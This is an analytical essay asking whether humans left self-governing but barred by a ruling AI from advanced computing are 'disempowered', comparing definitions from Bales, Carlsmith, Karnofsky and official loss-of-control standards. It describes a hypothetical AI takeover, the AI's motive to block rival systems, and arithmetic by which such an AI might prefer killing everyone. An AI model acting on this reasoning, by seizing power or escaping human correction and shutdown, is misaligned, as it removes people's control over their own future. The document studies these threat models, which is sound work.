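# Whether Humans Left Free but Denied Advanced Computing Are Disempowered

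## What is the scenario, and why would an AI leave people free but ban advanced computing?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase *human disempowerment* for outcomes in which humanity loses power, often to AI systems. The route they discuss most is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems actively seize power. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that the most straightforward way of building AI strong enough to transform science and technology probably leads to a takeover. Humanity might also lose power if a small group used AI to rule everyone else, or if the world grew too complex for anyone to steer. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) sets those routes aside in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and asks whether an AI takeover would necessarily disempower humans,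 a question he thinks others have neglected.

Suppose an AI defeated humanity and then left people almost entirely alone, but banned advanced computing so that they could not build a second AI to challenge it. People would keep their lives, towns and governments, but they would live permanently under a power they could not remove. Whether they would have lost control depends on what "control" means.

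### The base case

In the base case, an AI holds more power than all human institutions combined. It may be one system or several that act as one. Billions of people live much as they choose. They pick their own governments, run their own courts, and teach what they like in their schools, including computer science. Farmers have tractors and fertiliser, and hospitals have surgeons, vaccines and antibiotics. People may use older computers and build more of them, as long as the machines are too weak to produce a dangerous AI even when thousands are wired together.

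Only the AI has advanced chips and the means of making them. When a government or a company starts to rebuild those means, the AI always stops it. It does nothing else. It collects no taxes, employs nobody, censors no newspapers and backs no candidates. It also doesn't help people. They must find their own cures for diseases, and the AI does not step in if two countries go to war. It took its position without anyone's consent, and how it did so makes no difference.

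*Compute* means processing power, the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can do. Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using thousands of specialised chips. Bales notes that growth in computing power has driven much of the recent progress, though people disagree about how much further progress more of it will bring. Using the trained model also takes chips, because every answer or action requires further calculation, called *inference*. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a world in which AI can do most labour and the amount of inference an actor can run is a prime determinant of economic power, much as labour is now. So people without advanced chips would lack the means to train a rival AI or run one at scale.

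Chips are also unusually easy to ban. The factories that make the most advanced ones, known as *fabs*, print circuits onto silicon at a scale of billionths of a metre. A fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and depends on machines that very few companies know how to make, so it would be hard to build one in secret. An AI watching for fabs and large data centres would have fairly few places to check.

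The term *decisive strategic advantage* appears throughout the literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against everyone else combined. Bales contrasts it with a multipolar world, where several AI systems compete and people might ally with some of them against others. In the base case, people have no such allies, and they could not stop the AI from doing a great deal more to them than it does.

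### The motive

An AI could have a reason to ban advanced computing even if it neither hated people nor wanted to rule them. Bales follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in treating power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. On that definition, having more power would help an AI achieve almost any goal. A rival that could take the AI's resources or switch it off would threaten nearly every goal the AI might have.

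Bales gives two reasons why such a system might want power over people in particular. Human labour could be useful to it, and people left free could be dangerous to it, since they might try to shut it down or build a competing system. The first reason doesn't apply in the base case, where the AI employs nobody. The risk of shutdown is also small, because the AI has overwhelming power. The main remaining danger is a competing system. People in the base case have presumably built one very powerful AI already (the one that now rules), so they know that it is possible and roughly how they did it, and they might do it again if they had the chips and enough time.

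The AI therefore has to remove only one capacity and can leave the people who have it alive. Bales says in passing that an AI might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies away from people to stop them from being a threat. He compares this to existing government restrictions on what individuals may have. A private citizen cannot lawfully keep plutonium or smallpox at home, and hardly anyone's life is worse for it. Bales does not say which technologies the AI would restrict, but advanced computing is the natural candidate because any rival AI would have to run on it.

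Whether the list would stay short is harder to predict, because it depends on the AI's goals. Bales distinguishes *narrowly-scoped* goals from *broadly-scoped* ones, which apply over long times and large scales. In his example, a stock-trading system that only has to say within the next minute whether a particular trade is wise has little use for the rest of the world, but one that aims to make money could always pursue more of it, with no limit on when or how. If a system with such a broad goal also optimises hard, it might treat even slight human interference as worth eliminating. It might ban chips first, then rockets and biology laboratories, and end up much more repressive than in the base case.

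An AI that bans only advanced chips either has fairly modest goals or puts some value on leaving people to run their own affairs. Bales mostly assumes that AI goals will involve no respect for human flourishing, but he relaxes this assumption once to imagine AI systems that take most of the galaxy and leave Earth largely to its inhabitants. They might do this out of a minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or out of prudence, if people held weapons so destructive that taking Earth was not worth the retaliation. The second reason does not fit the base case, in which people have no leverage over the AI and depend entirely on its *forbearance*, meaning its continued choice not to use power that it has.

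### How strong would the AI have to be?

The motive also implies a minimum and a maximum for the AI's strength, and Bales calls the range between them the *Goldilocks zone*. An AI below this range cannot impose anything on anyone, while an AI above it has hardly any reason to exercise power over people, because they have so little to offer it and pose so little danger to it. For the ban to make sense, the AI must be strong enough to enforce it everywhere but weak enough that something people might build could hurt it.

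Bales reasons that if capabilities grow fairly continuously, some AI system should pass through that band. But he also takes seriously the possibility that the band is empty, because any system able to control humanity would already be too capable to gain much from human labour or fear much from human anger. He leaves the question open, which seems right given how little anyone knows about such systems.

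In the base case, the zone seems to extend higher than in Bales's general discussion. He puts the upper limit where people stop being a threat, which might happen quite early if they have only 1990s technology. But the ban is aimed at the strongest AI that people could build if nobody stopped them, and an AI unconcerned about human armies could still have reason to worry about that one.

The ruling AI can also build successors, with far more chips and presumably more skill, so its lead over anything made on Earth should grow with time. Bales allows that human disempowerment might be temporary for a related reason, since a system could disempower people while it passes through the zone and leave them alone afterwards. On that account, the ban would be temporary too. But it would be optimistic to count on this. If the ban takes almost no effort to maintain, the AI needs almost no reason to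 keep it, and may never get round to lifting it even after outgrowing the danger.

Bales also mentions that an AI's abilities might be uneven, strong in the ways that win power and weak in others. Suppose it has overwhelming force but is not especially good at telling what an unfamiliar program will do. It could not safely let people have advanced computers and rely on inspecting the programs they ran, so it would do better to take the computers away.

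### Would the AI need a ban at all?

One argument from online discussions of AI takeover is that an AI drawing on the resources of the solar system would not need to ban advanced computing. It would have far more compute than people could ever assemble on Earth, so it could let them build whatever they liked and defeat whatever they built.

This is a good argument that the AI would not have to ban advanced computing, but a weaker one that it would choose not to. Nobody knows how fights between AI systems of very different sizes would go, and intuitions about armies may not carry over, because one clever discovery could matter more than numbers. Even an AI that expected to win would have reason to impose the ban if that were easier than the alternative, and the ban would take little effort.

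Some invented numbers show how cheap. Let *V* be everything the AI holds, and let *q* be the chance that people with free access to chips eventually build something that takes it all away. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, tolerating human computing costs it *q* × *V* on average. Say that *V* is the Milky Way, with roughly a hundred billion stars, and *q* is one in a billion. The expected loss is then a hundred stars. Keeping fabs off one small planet would surely cost less than that. The argument from overwhelming strength therefore works only if *q* is practically zero or if the AI does not care about losses that are tiny as a share of what it has. (Plenty of possible AIs might not care. An AI with modest goals could have all it needed after the first star.)

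The AI could also allow people advanced computers and monitor how they used them. It might put controls inside every machine or assign a small robotic guard to every person. This would again take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, and people would keep far more technology and wealth. But it would require constantly understanding what billions of people were running on their machines, even when they tried to hide it. Watching for fabs is simpler and less intrusive, since people would at least have some privacy at home. It is hard to say which approach an AI would pick. The choice would depend a good deal on whether it cared more about human wealth or human privacy, if it cared about either.

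The arithmetic that supports the ban would also lead an AI to kill everyone if it counted even tiny risks and gave no weight to human lives. No ban is perfect, and the Sun has about five billion years left in which someone could build an AI on hardware that the ruling AI fails to recognise as a computer. If the chance of that is one in a trillion, the ruling AI's expected loss is still a tenth of a star on the same assumptions. Killing everyone would remove both that risk and the need to enforce a ban.

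Many people who work on the subject expect a superhuman AI to kill everyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this view in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a podcast episode about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares said yes, if people build it soon with anything like modern methods. One reason to expect this is that an AI might kill people to remove a possible competitor. Another is that it might disregard people and use up what they need to live as it gathers matter and energy.

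The argument that an AI would spare people rests on the same small numbers. If sparing humanity means giving up a tenth of a star out of a hundred billion and doing some policing, an AI with even a very slight preference for leaving people alive and self-governing would do so. Whether an AI that had seized power against human wishes would have such a preference is disputed, and the arithmetic cannot settle it. The base case assumes that the AI lets people live, so the question about control is conditional on that assumption, and answering it provides no evidence that people would survive a takeover.

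### Tegmark's scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve ways the future might go after advanced AI arrives, several of which are similar to the base case. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarises each.

The closest of Tegmark's scenarios is the *Gatekeeper*, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. As in the base case, the AI bans one thing and otherwise interferes little. But somebody creates the Gatekeeper with that goal, whereas nobody in the base case asked for the ban. People under the Gatekeeper also have more advanced technology. Helper robots only slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and some people have merged with machines. Conn's summary still describes technological progress as "forever stymied", so in Tegmark's scenario even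 a minimal ban has effects well beyond the one thing it forbids.

Two of the scenarios block superintelligence without an AI. In *1984*, a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently curtails progress toward superintelligence. The ban is much like the one in the base case, but differs in who enforces it and how closely they watch everyone. In *Reversion*, people return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. They also lack the means to build a superintelligence, but they give up far more than people in the base case, who keep their tractors, hospitals and old computers.

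The AIs in the *Protector God* and *Zookeeper* scenarios have power similar to that of the AI in the base case. The Protector God is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful, and it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. The AI in the base case intervenes just as sparingly, but it does not work for human happiness, and anyone who tries to build a fab will discover it. The Zookeeper keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. People in the base case are equally at the AI's mercy, but they have kept their own laws, cities and elections, and some of them could live their whole lives without running into the ban.

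## What do "disempowerment" and "loss of control" mean, and does the scenario fit?

"Power" has more than one meaning, so two people in the base case could disagree about whether they had lost any and both be right. A farmer might never want a faster computer and never feel that she had lost power, while a minister in the same country who hoped to build a chip factory would feel the loss at once.

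Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-over* is, roughly, the ability to get other people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, as a general can with soldiers. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Someone who learns to drive or inherits money gains power-to, usually without commanding anybody. Bales uses these two ideas to define three kinds of human disempowerment, which he calls domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. An AI could inflict any one of them without the others.

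### Domination

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses the role to improve their skills and help their careers. Saying that the coach disempowers them would be odd. Bales therefore counts power over others as disempowerment only when it is illegitimate, and he calls such power *domination*.

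He mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate. He thinks one plausible factor is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard for them. The AI in the base case could do both. Its subjects also never consented and can't leave the team.

On this account, an AI can dominate people without ever giving them an order, because the ability to control them is enough. Bales thinks that AI systems that control crucial military and economic systems would plausibly dominate humans in this potential sense, since nothing could pressure the AI systems into considering human interests. He allows for exceptions, such as a group of AI systems that might set up institutions limiting what any member can do to people. No such institution protects people in the base case, so they are subject to potential domination. Some philosophers hold that such unused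 power already makes people unfree. Bales takes no position on that and suggests that readers who don't see unused power as disempowering should concentrate on his other two kinds.

Most of his discussion concerns active domination, where the AI actually uses its power. The base case has some of this too. When a government starts to build a fab and the AI stops it, the AI makes people do something other than what they had chosen.

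Someone might reply that the ban is good for people, because the rival AI they would have built might have killed them all. Bales discusses a lenient view on which power that benefits people doesn't dominate them, whatever its holder intended. The ban could meet that standard by luck. He prefers a stricter view, on which power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it for their benefit, and any accidental benefit is weighed against the harm of being dominated. The stricter view seems better here because the AI imposes the ban to protect itself, so any benefit to people could disappear as soon as the AI's interests changed.

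### Incapacitation

Power-to covers everything a person is able to do, but Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life, which he thinks is especially important. An AI would *incapacitate* people if it undermined their ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and find meaning in what they do.

At first glance, the ban does not incapacitate anyone. The farmer still has her land, her family and her tractor, and even the minister is free to go home. People have lost some power-to, since they can no longer do the many things that need advanced chips, but losing options is different from losing the ability to live well. This verdict could change if much of ordinary life, or of the medicine that keeps people alive, turned out to depend on those chips.

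### Disenfranchisement

Humanity suffers *disenfranchisement*, in Bales's sense, to the extent that it loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. AI systems would then play the key role in how society develops. Bales counts human influence of any kind, democratic or not. If a single dictator ruled the world, most people would have no say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be making the decisions.

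People in the base case keep a good deal of influence. They can have a revolution, found a religion or abolish private property, and the AI won't interfere. But they can't build advanced AI or anything that requires it, and they have no say in what the ruling AI does with its power.

In the scenario where AI systems take most of the galaxy and leave Earth to its inhabitants, Bales calls humanity largely disenfranchised because it has no say in "the broadest sweep of civilisation", even if it governs Earth well. The same verdict applies if the AI in the base case also expands into space. The verdict is less clear if the AI stays near Earth and only enforces the ban. People would still make most decisions, but they could no longer decide whether to build advanced computers, which may be the most important decision.

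Disenfranchisement could also make extinction more likely. Bales points out that people who care whether humanity continues make many of today's important decisions, and that this protects humanity. In the base case, people still make most of the decisions about their own societies, but the AI could end those societies at any time and may not care whether they continue.

Bales also mentions a subtler possibility, in which AI systems shape what people believe and want so that people freely choose whatever suits the AI. He does not class this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. The base case rules this out by assuming that the AI censors nothing and backs no candidates, but people living there would find that hard to check.

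### Does an AI's gain have to be a human loss?

Bales thinks that a tempting argument for why people in the base case are disempowered equivocates, using one word in two senses. According to this argument, the AI has gained an enormous amount of power, and when one party gains power another loses it, so humans must have lost power.

Domination, meaning illegitimate power over another party, disempowers that party by definition. But one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. Bales imagines a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer and becomes rich. She can now do far more than before, and so can the patients she cures.

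The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it would help them with almost any goal, an idea that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses under the name in its title. That is a claim about power-to, about what AI systems will be able to achieve. The claim that one party's power comes at another's expense is true of domination. Put the two together and nothing follows about humans. (Even if every gain in power did cost somebody something, Bales adds, the losers might be animals or aliens.)

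Bales thinks better arguments can replace the bad one. An AI might seek power over people as a means to its other ends, for the same reasons that make a ban attractive. It might also deprive people of things while gaining power-to. A thief leaves the victim with less, and a buyer who takes the last easily reached ore leaves less for everybody else, though a company that invents a new way of mining can leave everyone with more metal. And an AI might use its power-to in ways that change the world people have to live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that someone who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations will have to live with.

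These arguments depend on further facts about how the AI behaves. Bales stresses that an AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. War is risky and does damage even to the stronger side, and on a prominent view, countries that trade with each other have more reason to keep the peace. An AI that wanted human labour could pay for it. These considerations matter little in the base case, because the AI wants nothing that people make and runs almost no risk by coercing them.

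If the same AI had settled around a distant star, used only material no human could ever reach, and had no way to return, it would have just as much power-to, but nobody on Earth would be worse off. People in the base case are worse off because the AI is close enough to coerce them and does so whenever they try to build a fab.

But the gap Bales identifies is narrow for an AI this strong. An AI that can do nearly anything can also coerce anyone within its reach, so potential domination follows almost automatically from its power-to. The other two kinds do not follow in the same way, because a very powerful AI could leave people all the means of a good life and, if it chose, the big decisions too.

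### Other definitions of disempowerment and takeover

Bales is unusual in separating these kinds. Most writers use one word and leave readers to work out what it covers.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the source of one of the most widely used versions of the argument. The fifth of its six premises is that AI systems seeking power will end up "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" ("~" means "nearly"). The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise a 40% chance if the earlier ones were true, and the sixth a 95% chance if the fifth was. He evidently did not treat disempowerment as an existential catastrophe by definition, since he left a 5% chance that it would not be one.

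He never defines disempowerment exactly, but he makes clear that it is relative. He writes of humans ending up disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created", and compares them to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. His test is whether humans "have been left out". The base case fits this fairly well, because people there have been left out of any decision about the AI that rules them. The chimpanzee comparison also suggests that people could live comfortably and still be disempowered, since chimpanzees in a forest that nobody enters may live much as they like while humans still decide whether the forest stays.

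But Carlsmith also calls the outcome the "full disempowerment of humanity", and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* repeats the phrase in its summary of his argument. "Full" is harder to apply to people who hold elections and run their own courts. Carlsmith discusses an intermediate possibility, in which humans can't get rid of a misaligned AI, or won't make the sacrifices required, and share power with it without "losing power entirely". They might reach a compromise or confine the AI to a limited domain. He finds such scenarios strange and doesn't analyse them in depth, but he suspects they would be dire and perhaps unstable, because an AI with long-term goals would keep seeking more power.

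The base case resembles this with the roles reversed, since the AI confines people to a domain. People would share power only in a weak sense, because they could do nothing to protect their share. So the base case is probably disempowerment on Carlsmith's account, although not obviously "full" disempowerment.

Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, if people choose to do so knowing what they are doing and why. He wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them. The AI in the base case imposed its rule, so the possibility of a good, voluntary handover does not justify that rule.

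A looser definition, used by some people in online discussions, counts as an AI takeover any scenario in which AI systems, other than those that began as copies of human minds, end up with most of the power or resources. It would still be a takeover if AI systems gained legal rights, obeyed the law and gradually came to own most of the world's wealth while humans went on thriving. A takeover is *bad* only if the AI systems seriously violate human norms of cooperation on the way, for instance by violence or lawbreaking, or if the resulting future has very little value. The base case is certainly a takeover on this definition, and it is a bad one if the AI won by force, even if everyone lives happily afterwards.

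Holden Karnofsky set a much harsher-sounding standard in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI could beat all of humanity in a conflict even if each system was only about as capable as a person, because there could be so many of them. By "defeat" he meant that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". People sometimes read this as a description of disempowerment. On that reading, the base case hardly fits, because the AI kills and enslaves nobody and contains people only by keeping them away from one technology.

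But Karnofsky was defining defeat, which depends on what AI could do. The AI in the base case could kill or enslave everyone tomorrow, so it has defeated humanity in the sense that concerned him. He also expected that AI systems able to defeat humanity would, by default, run the world entirely according to their own goals, which the AI in the base case doesn't do.

### Loss of control

Official definitions of "loss of control" are narrower than disempowerment. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut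 down a model.

Both definitions are about control of the AI. The base case easily meets them, because nobody directs the ruling AI and nobody can change it or switch it off. An AI that escaped to another star and never affected anyone again would also meet them, even though people would keep control of everything else they had. Conversely, a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI could overpower everyone else without any loss of control in the official sense.

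Whether people in the base case have lost control depends on what is being controlled. They have completely lost control of the AI, but they still control most of their laws and daily lives, at least for as long as the AI allows it. Neither official definition is enough to settle the larger question of whether they have lost control of humanity's future.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the base case fit? |
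|---|---|---|
| Bales: domination | Illegitimate power over people, used or unused | Yes |
| Bales: incapacitation | Loss of the capacity to build a flourishing daily life | No, at first look |
| Bales: disenfranchisement | Loss of human influence over the shape of civilisation | Largely |
| Carlsmith: disempowerment | Nearly all humans permanently disempowered relative to AI systems | Probably, but perhaps not "fully" |
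| Takeover, in the loose sense | AI systems hold most of the power or resources | Yes |
| Karnofsky: defeat | AI systems able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone | Yes, as an ability the AI mostly leaves unused |
| International AI Safety Report: loss of control | AI systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Yes |
| EU code of practice: loss of control | Humans unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes |

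### What did AI researchers think they were predicting?

The vagueness matters because people quote probabilities of disempowerment. The best-known figures come from a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the results of the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Other participants received slightly different wordings, and depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance above 10%.

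These answers are now three years old. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran the survey again in 2024, after earlier editions in 2016 and 2022. Other researchers have also reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. One would expect more worry from people who chose to attend an event on the subject. The wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years or more between the surveys.

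I can only guess whether the AI researchers would have counted the base case, because the question includes no definition that could settle it. The base case is permanent, or at least has no end in sight, but the words "similarly" and "severe" make extinction the standard of comparison. A respondent who thought about how people's lives would go would surely not put a world of free, self-governing societies in the same class as a world with nobody in it. One who thought mainly about humanity's chance to shape the distant future might, because both outcomes end that chance.

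Most respondents would probably have left the base case out. The phrase comes right after "human extinction", and the survey used it to separate such outcomes from less severe ones. If so, the median of 5% leaves out some futures that Bales would call disenfranchisement and that others would call a takeover. The median doesn't measure the probability of a future like the base case, and it isn't evidence that such a future is unlikely.

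Another version of the question asked about human inability to control future AI systems *causing* extinction or severe disempowerment. This wording treats loss of control as one event and disempowerment as a possible result, which fits the official definitions. People could lose control of an AI before they knew how it would affect them.

### Is the word too vague to be useful?

Critics in online discussions object that "disempowerment" covers futures with almost nothing in common. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income, but their standard of living is high and the AI systems treat them well. In another, AI systems keep humans in permanent poverty and oppression. A writer could use the comfortable version to argue that disempowerment is likely, then use the oppressive version to argue that it would be terrible.

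Defenders have replied that by "disempowerment" they mainly mean extinction or lasting oppression, and that the ambiguity affects only one step of their argument, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would try to disempower people. This is a large concession, because much depends on that step. Someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans will think the comfortable future far more likely than the oppressive one. An argument that AI systems would "disempower" people does not show which future to expect unless it distinguishes the two.

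The base case makes the problem worse because it doesn't closely resemble either future. People there govern themselves and may become rich or poor by their own efforts, which is better than oppression. But they live under a prohibition they cannot challenge, and the critics' comfortable future need not include one. Specifying the kind of disempowerment removes much of the confusion. People who disagree about whether the base case is "disempowerment" might agree that it involves domination, a large amount of disenfranchisement and little obvious incapacitation.

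Bales leaves it somewhat open whether humans are disempowered when AI systems take the galaxy and humans keep a flourishing Earth, and he concedes that some people would refuse to call it that. He finds it hard to separate what the word means from whether the outcome is bad. He thinks that the worse it is for humanity to lose its say over the wider universe, the more reasonable it is to call that loss disempowerment.

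He does offer some considerations that bear on it. If AI systems already existed, had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence, but it would not follow that people should create such systems while they still had the choice. It also matters what the AI systems would do with their share, because losing the galaxy to a civilisation full of worthwhile lives would be less of a loss than seeing it filled with something of no value.

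Bales also asks whether morality is *insatiable*, meaning that it requires people to devote vast resources to doing good if they can. If it is, confining humanity to one planet would prevent an enormous amount of good, and "disempowerment" would be a natural word for it. The word seems too strong if a few billion people living well on Earth is close to the best anyone could reasonably ask for. The farmer and the minister could therefore agree about everything the AI had done and still disagree about whether to call it disempowerment.

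## How much could people still do without advanced computing?

In 1995, nearly six billion people lived without any chip as fast as the one in a modern phone. They married, farmed, held elections, wrote novels and fought over religion, and little of it needed more computing than the base case allows. People under the ban could still do all of this, and they would keep their laws and most of their industries, so most would not suffer incapacitation in Bales's sense. But power-to also covers many things people can do today only because they have very fast computers.

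### The practical losses

The biggest loss would be AI and all the work that AI systems could have done. Other losses would affect even people who never used AI.

People could still forecast the weather, but less well. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in every direction takes about sixteen times as much calculation, because there are eight times as many boxes and the computer has to work in time steps half as long. Forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, so with the machines of the 1990s the farmer might lose up to three days' warning of a storm. She would probably lose less, because part of the improvement came from satellites and better methods, which the ban doesn't cover.

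Drug and materials research would slow. Chemists use large computers to predict which molecules will stick to a protein, or which crystals might make a better battery, before anyone pays to make them. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that a laboratory might need months or years to work out. People could keep the millions of predicted shapes already public, but researchers would have to answer most new questions by laboratory experiment. Medical research would continue, since laboratories produced insulin, penicillin and the polio vaccine that way. But some people would die before cures arrived, and over a century that could be a great many people.

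Industry depends heavily on chips, but much less on advanced ones. A chip shortage in 2021 stopped production lines at car factories around the world, and many of the missing chips were old, cheap types. Tractors, washing machines and heart monitors can run on chips that the ban permits. People would lose recent smartphones. They would also lose search engines and video services on anything like their present scale, because those services need large data centres. Banks handled payments on 1980s mainframes and could do so again. An abrupt ban would still cause chaos for some years, because companies have built their ordering and record-keeping around machines that would no longer exist. People could die if hospitals or food suppliers failed to adapt in time.

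### Why the ban might spread

All this assumes that the line between permitted and forbidden computers stays fixed, but where the AI has to draw it depends on how much people know about building AI.

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three every year, it will be 243 times lower after five years, or 7,776 times lower if the yearly factor is six. A cluster far too small to be dangerous when the ban began could then be large enough.

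In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of 6 for progress in training methods. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 tests. Then they used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Results differed widely among the three families, so the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

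Ho and colleagues also had to assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt this. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without that period's main innovations. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested.

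Much of the remaining gain seems to come from innovations that help only when a lot of compute is available. The most important was the *transformer*, which replaced the older LSTM and is the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times more efficient at reaching a modest performance target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that it was about 350 times more efficient.

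People under the ban would be working at small scale. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. The table compares that rate with the other two, assuming the AI initially sets its limit at a thousandth of what a rival AI would need.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Total fall after five years | Time until the thousandfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
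| 1.5 times | 7.6 times | about 17 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | about 6 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | about 4 years |

Even the slowest of these rates uses up the margin within a generation, which is a short time for an AI that expects to rule indefinitely.

Progress under the ban could be slower still, because people would have no powerful machines on which to test new training methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method which helps only at large scale may look unimpressive on a small machine. Limits on compute would therefore make such methods harder to discover as well as harder to use. People also could not count on learning them from anyone else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute keep catching up with the leaders as long as the field shares some of its progress, but more slowly if the leaders keep their discoveries secret.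 In the base case, the leader is the ruling AI, which has strong reasons for secrecy.

On the other hand, the best-funded developers have had little reason to look for methods that suit small machines, because they could buy bigger ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people facing a long-term limit on compute might develop algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A society with centuries to work on the problem could make surprising progress. There must be some minimum amount of compute below which no method works, but nobody knows what it is, and the fact that the human brain runs on about 20 watts suggests it may be low.

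A fixed limit on computing probably wouldn't last forever. The AI could lower it, and people would lose their 1990s computers, then perhaps those of the 1970s, along with the medical scanners and weather models that run on them. It could instead leave the machines alone and forbid research on AI. To enforce that, it would have to close university departments and read what people publish, so the schools and newspapers of the base case would no longer be entirely free. Or it could set the limit so low at the outset that no likely discovery would matter. People would then lose more at once, but the AI would have less reason to interfere later, so a ban probably has to be harsh from the start if it is to stay confined to computers for centuries.

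### Putting a number on lost options

These losses are hard to add up because a late cure and a worse weather forecast have no common unit. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes one possible unit, also called empowerment, as a universal measure of how much control an agent has. In the paper's examples, very different advantages all increase what an agent can do: sugar gives a bacterium more time to move to new places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Empowerment measures only how much an agent's actions can change what it later perceives, regardless of what the agent wants.

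The definition comes from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's actions as a message and the state it ends up in as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent could send in this way:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is the resulting state. *I* is their *mutual information*, the number of bits someone would learn about the actions by seeing only the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the actions make no difference to the state, the maximum is zero bits.

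The formula is much simpler in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result. Nothing garbles the message, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains this, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves it. Two reachable states give one bit, four give two bits, and each further bit requires twice as many states.

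Klyubin and colleagues mainly consider the final state, but they also allow for counting the whole sequence of states that leads to it. Counting the whole sequence seems better for a society, because its members care about how they got somewhere as well as where they are.

Suppose a society has three ordinary options each decade, which are to become more religious, more commercial or more equal. Without the ban, it can also choose advanced computing, which gives it 16 options in every later decade. After one decade, there are four possible histories without the ban (2 bits) and three with it (1.58 bits). After two decades, there are 28 without the ban and nine with it. Of the 28, 16 start with computing, and 12 start with one of the three ordinary options and continue with any of the four.

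In general, after *n* decades there are 3ⁿ possible histories under the ban and 3ⁿ + (16ⁿ − 3ⁿ)/13 without it.

| Decades | Bits without the ban | Bits with the ban | Possible histories without the ban for each one with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 333 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 15.8 | 1.4 million |

The loss grows over time because a society with computing multiplies its possible histories by 16 every decade, while a society without it multiplies them by only three. These numbers are invented, but the gap would widen with any numbers as long as computing permanently adds options. A ban that people hardly notice in its first years could therefore deprive them of a great many possible histories over a long future. Their range of possible histories would still grow, and they would fall behind only relative to what they could have had.

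### Do more options mean more power?

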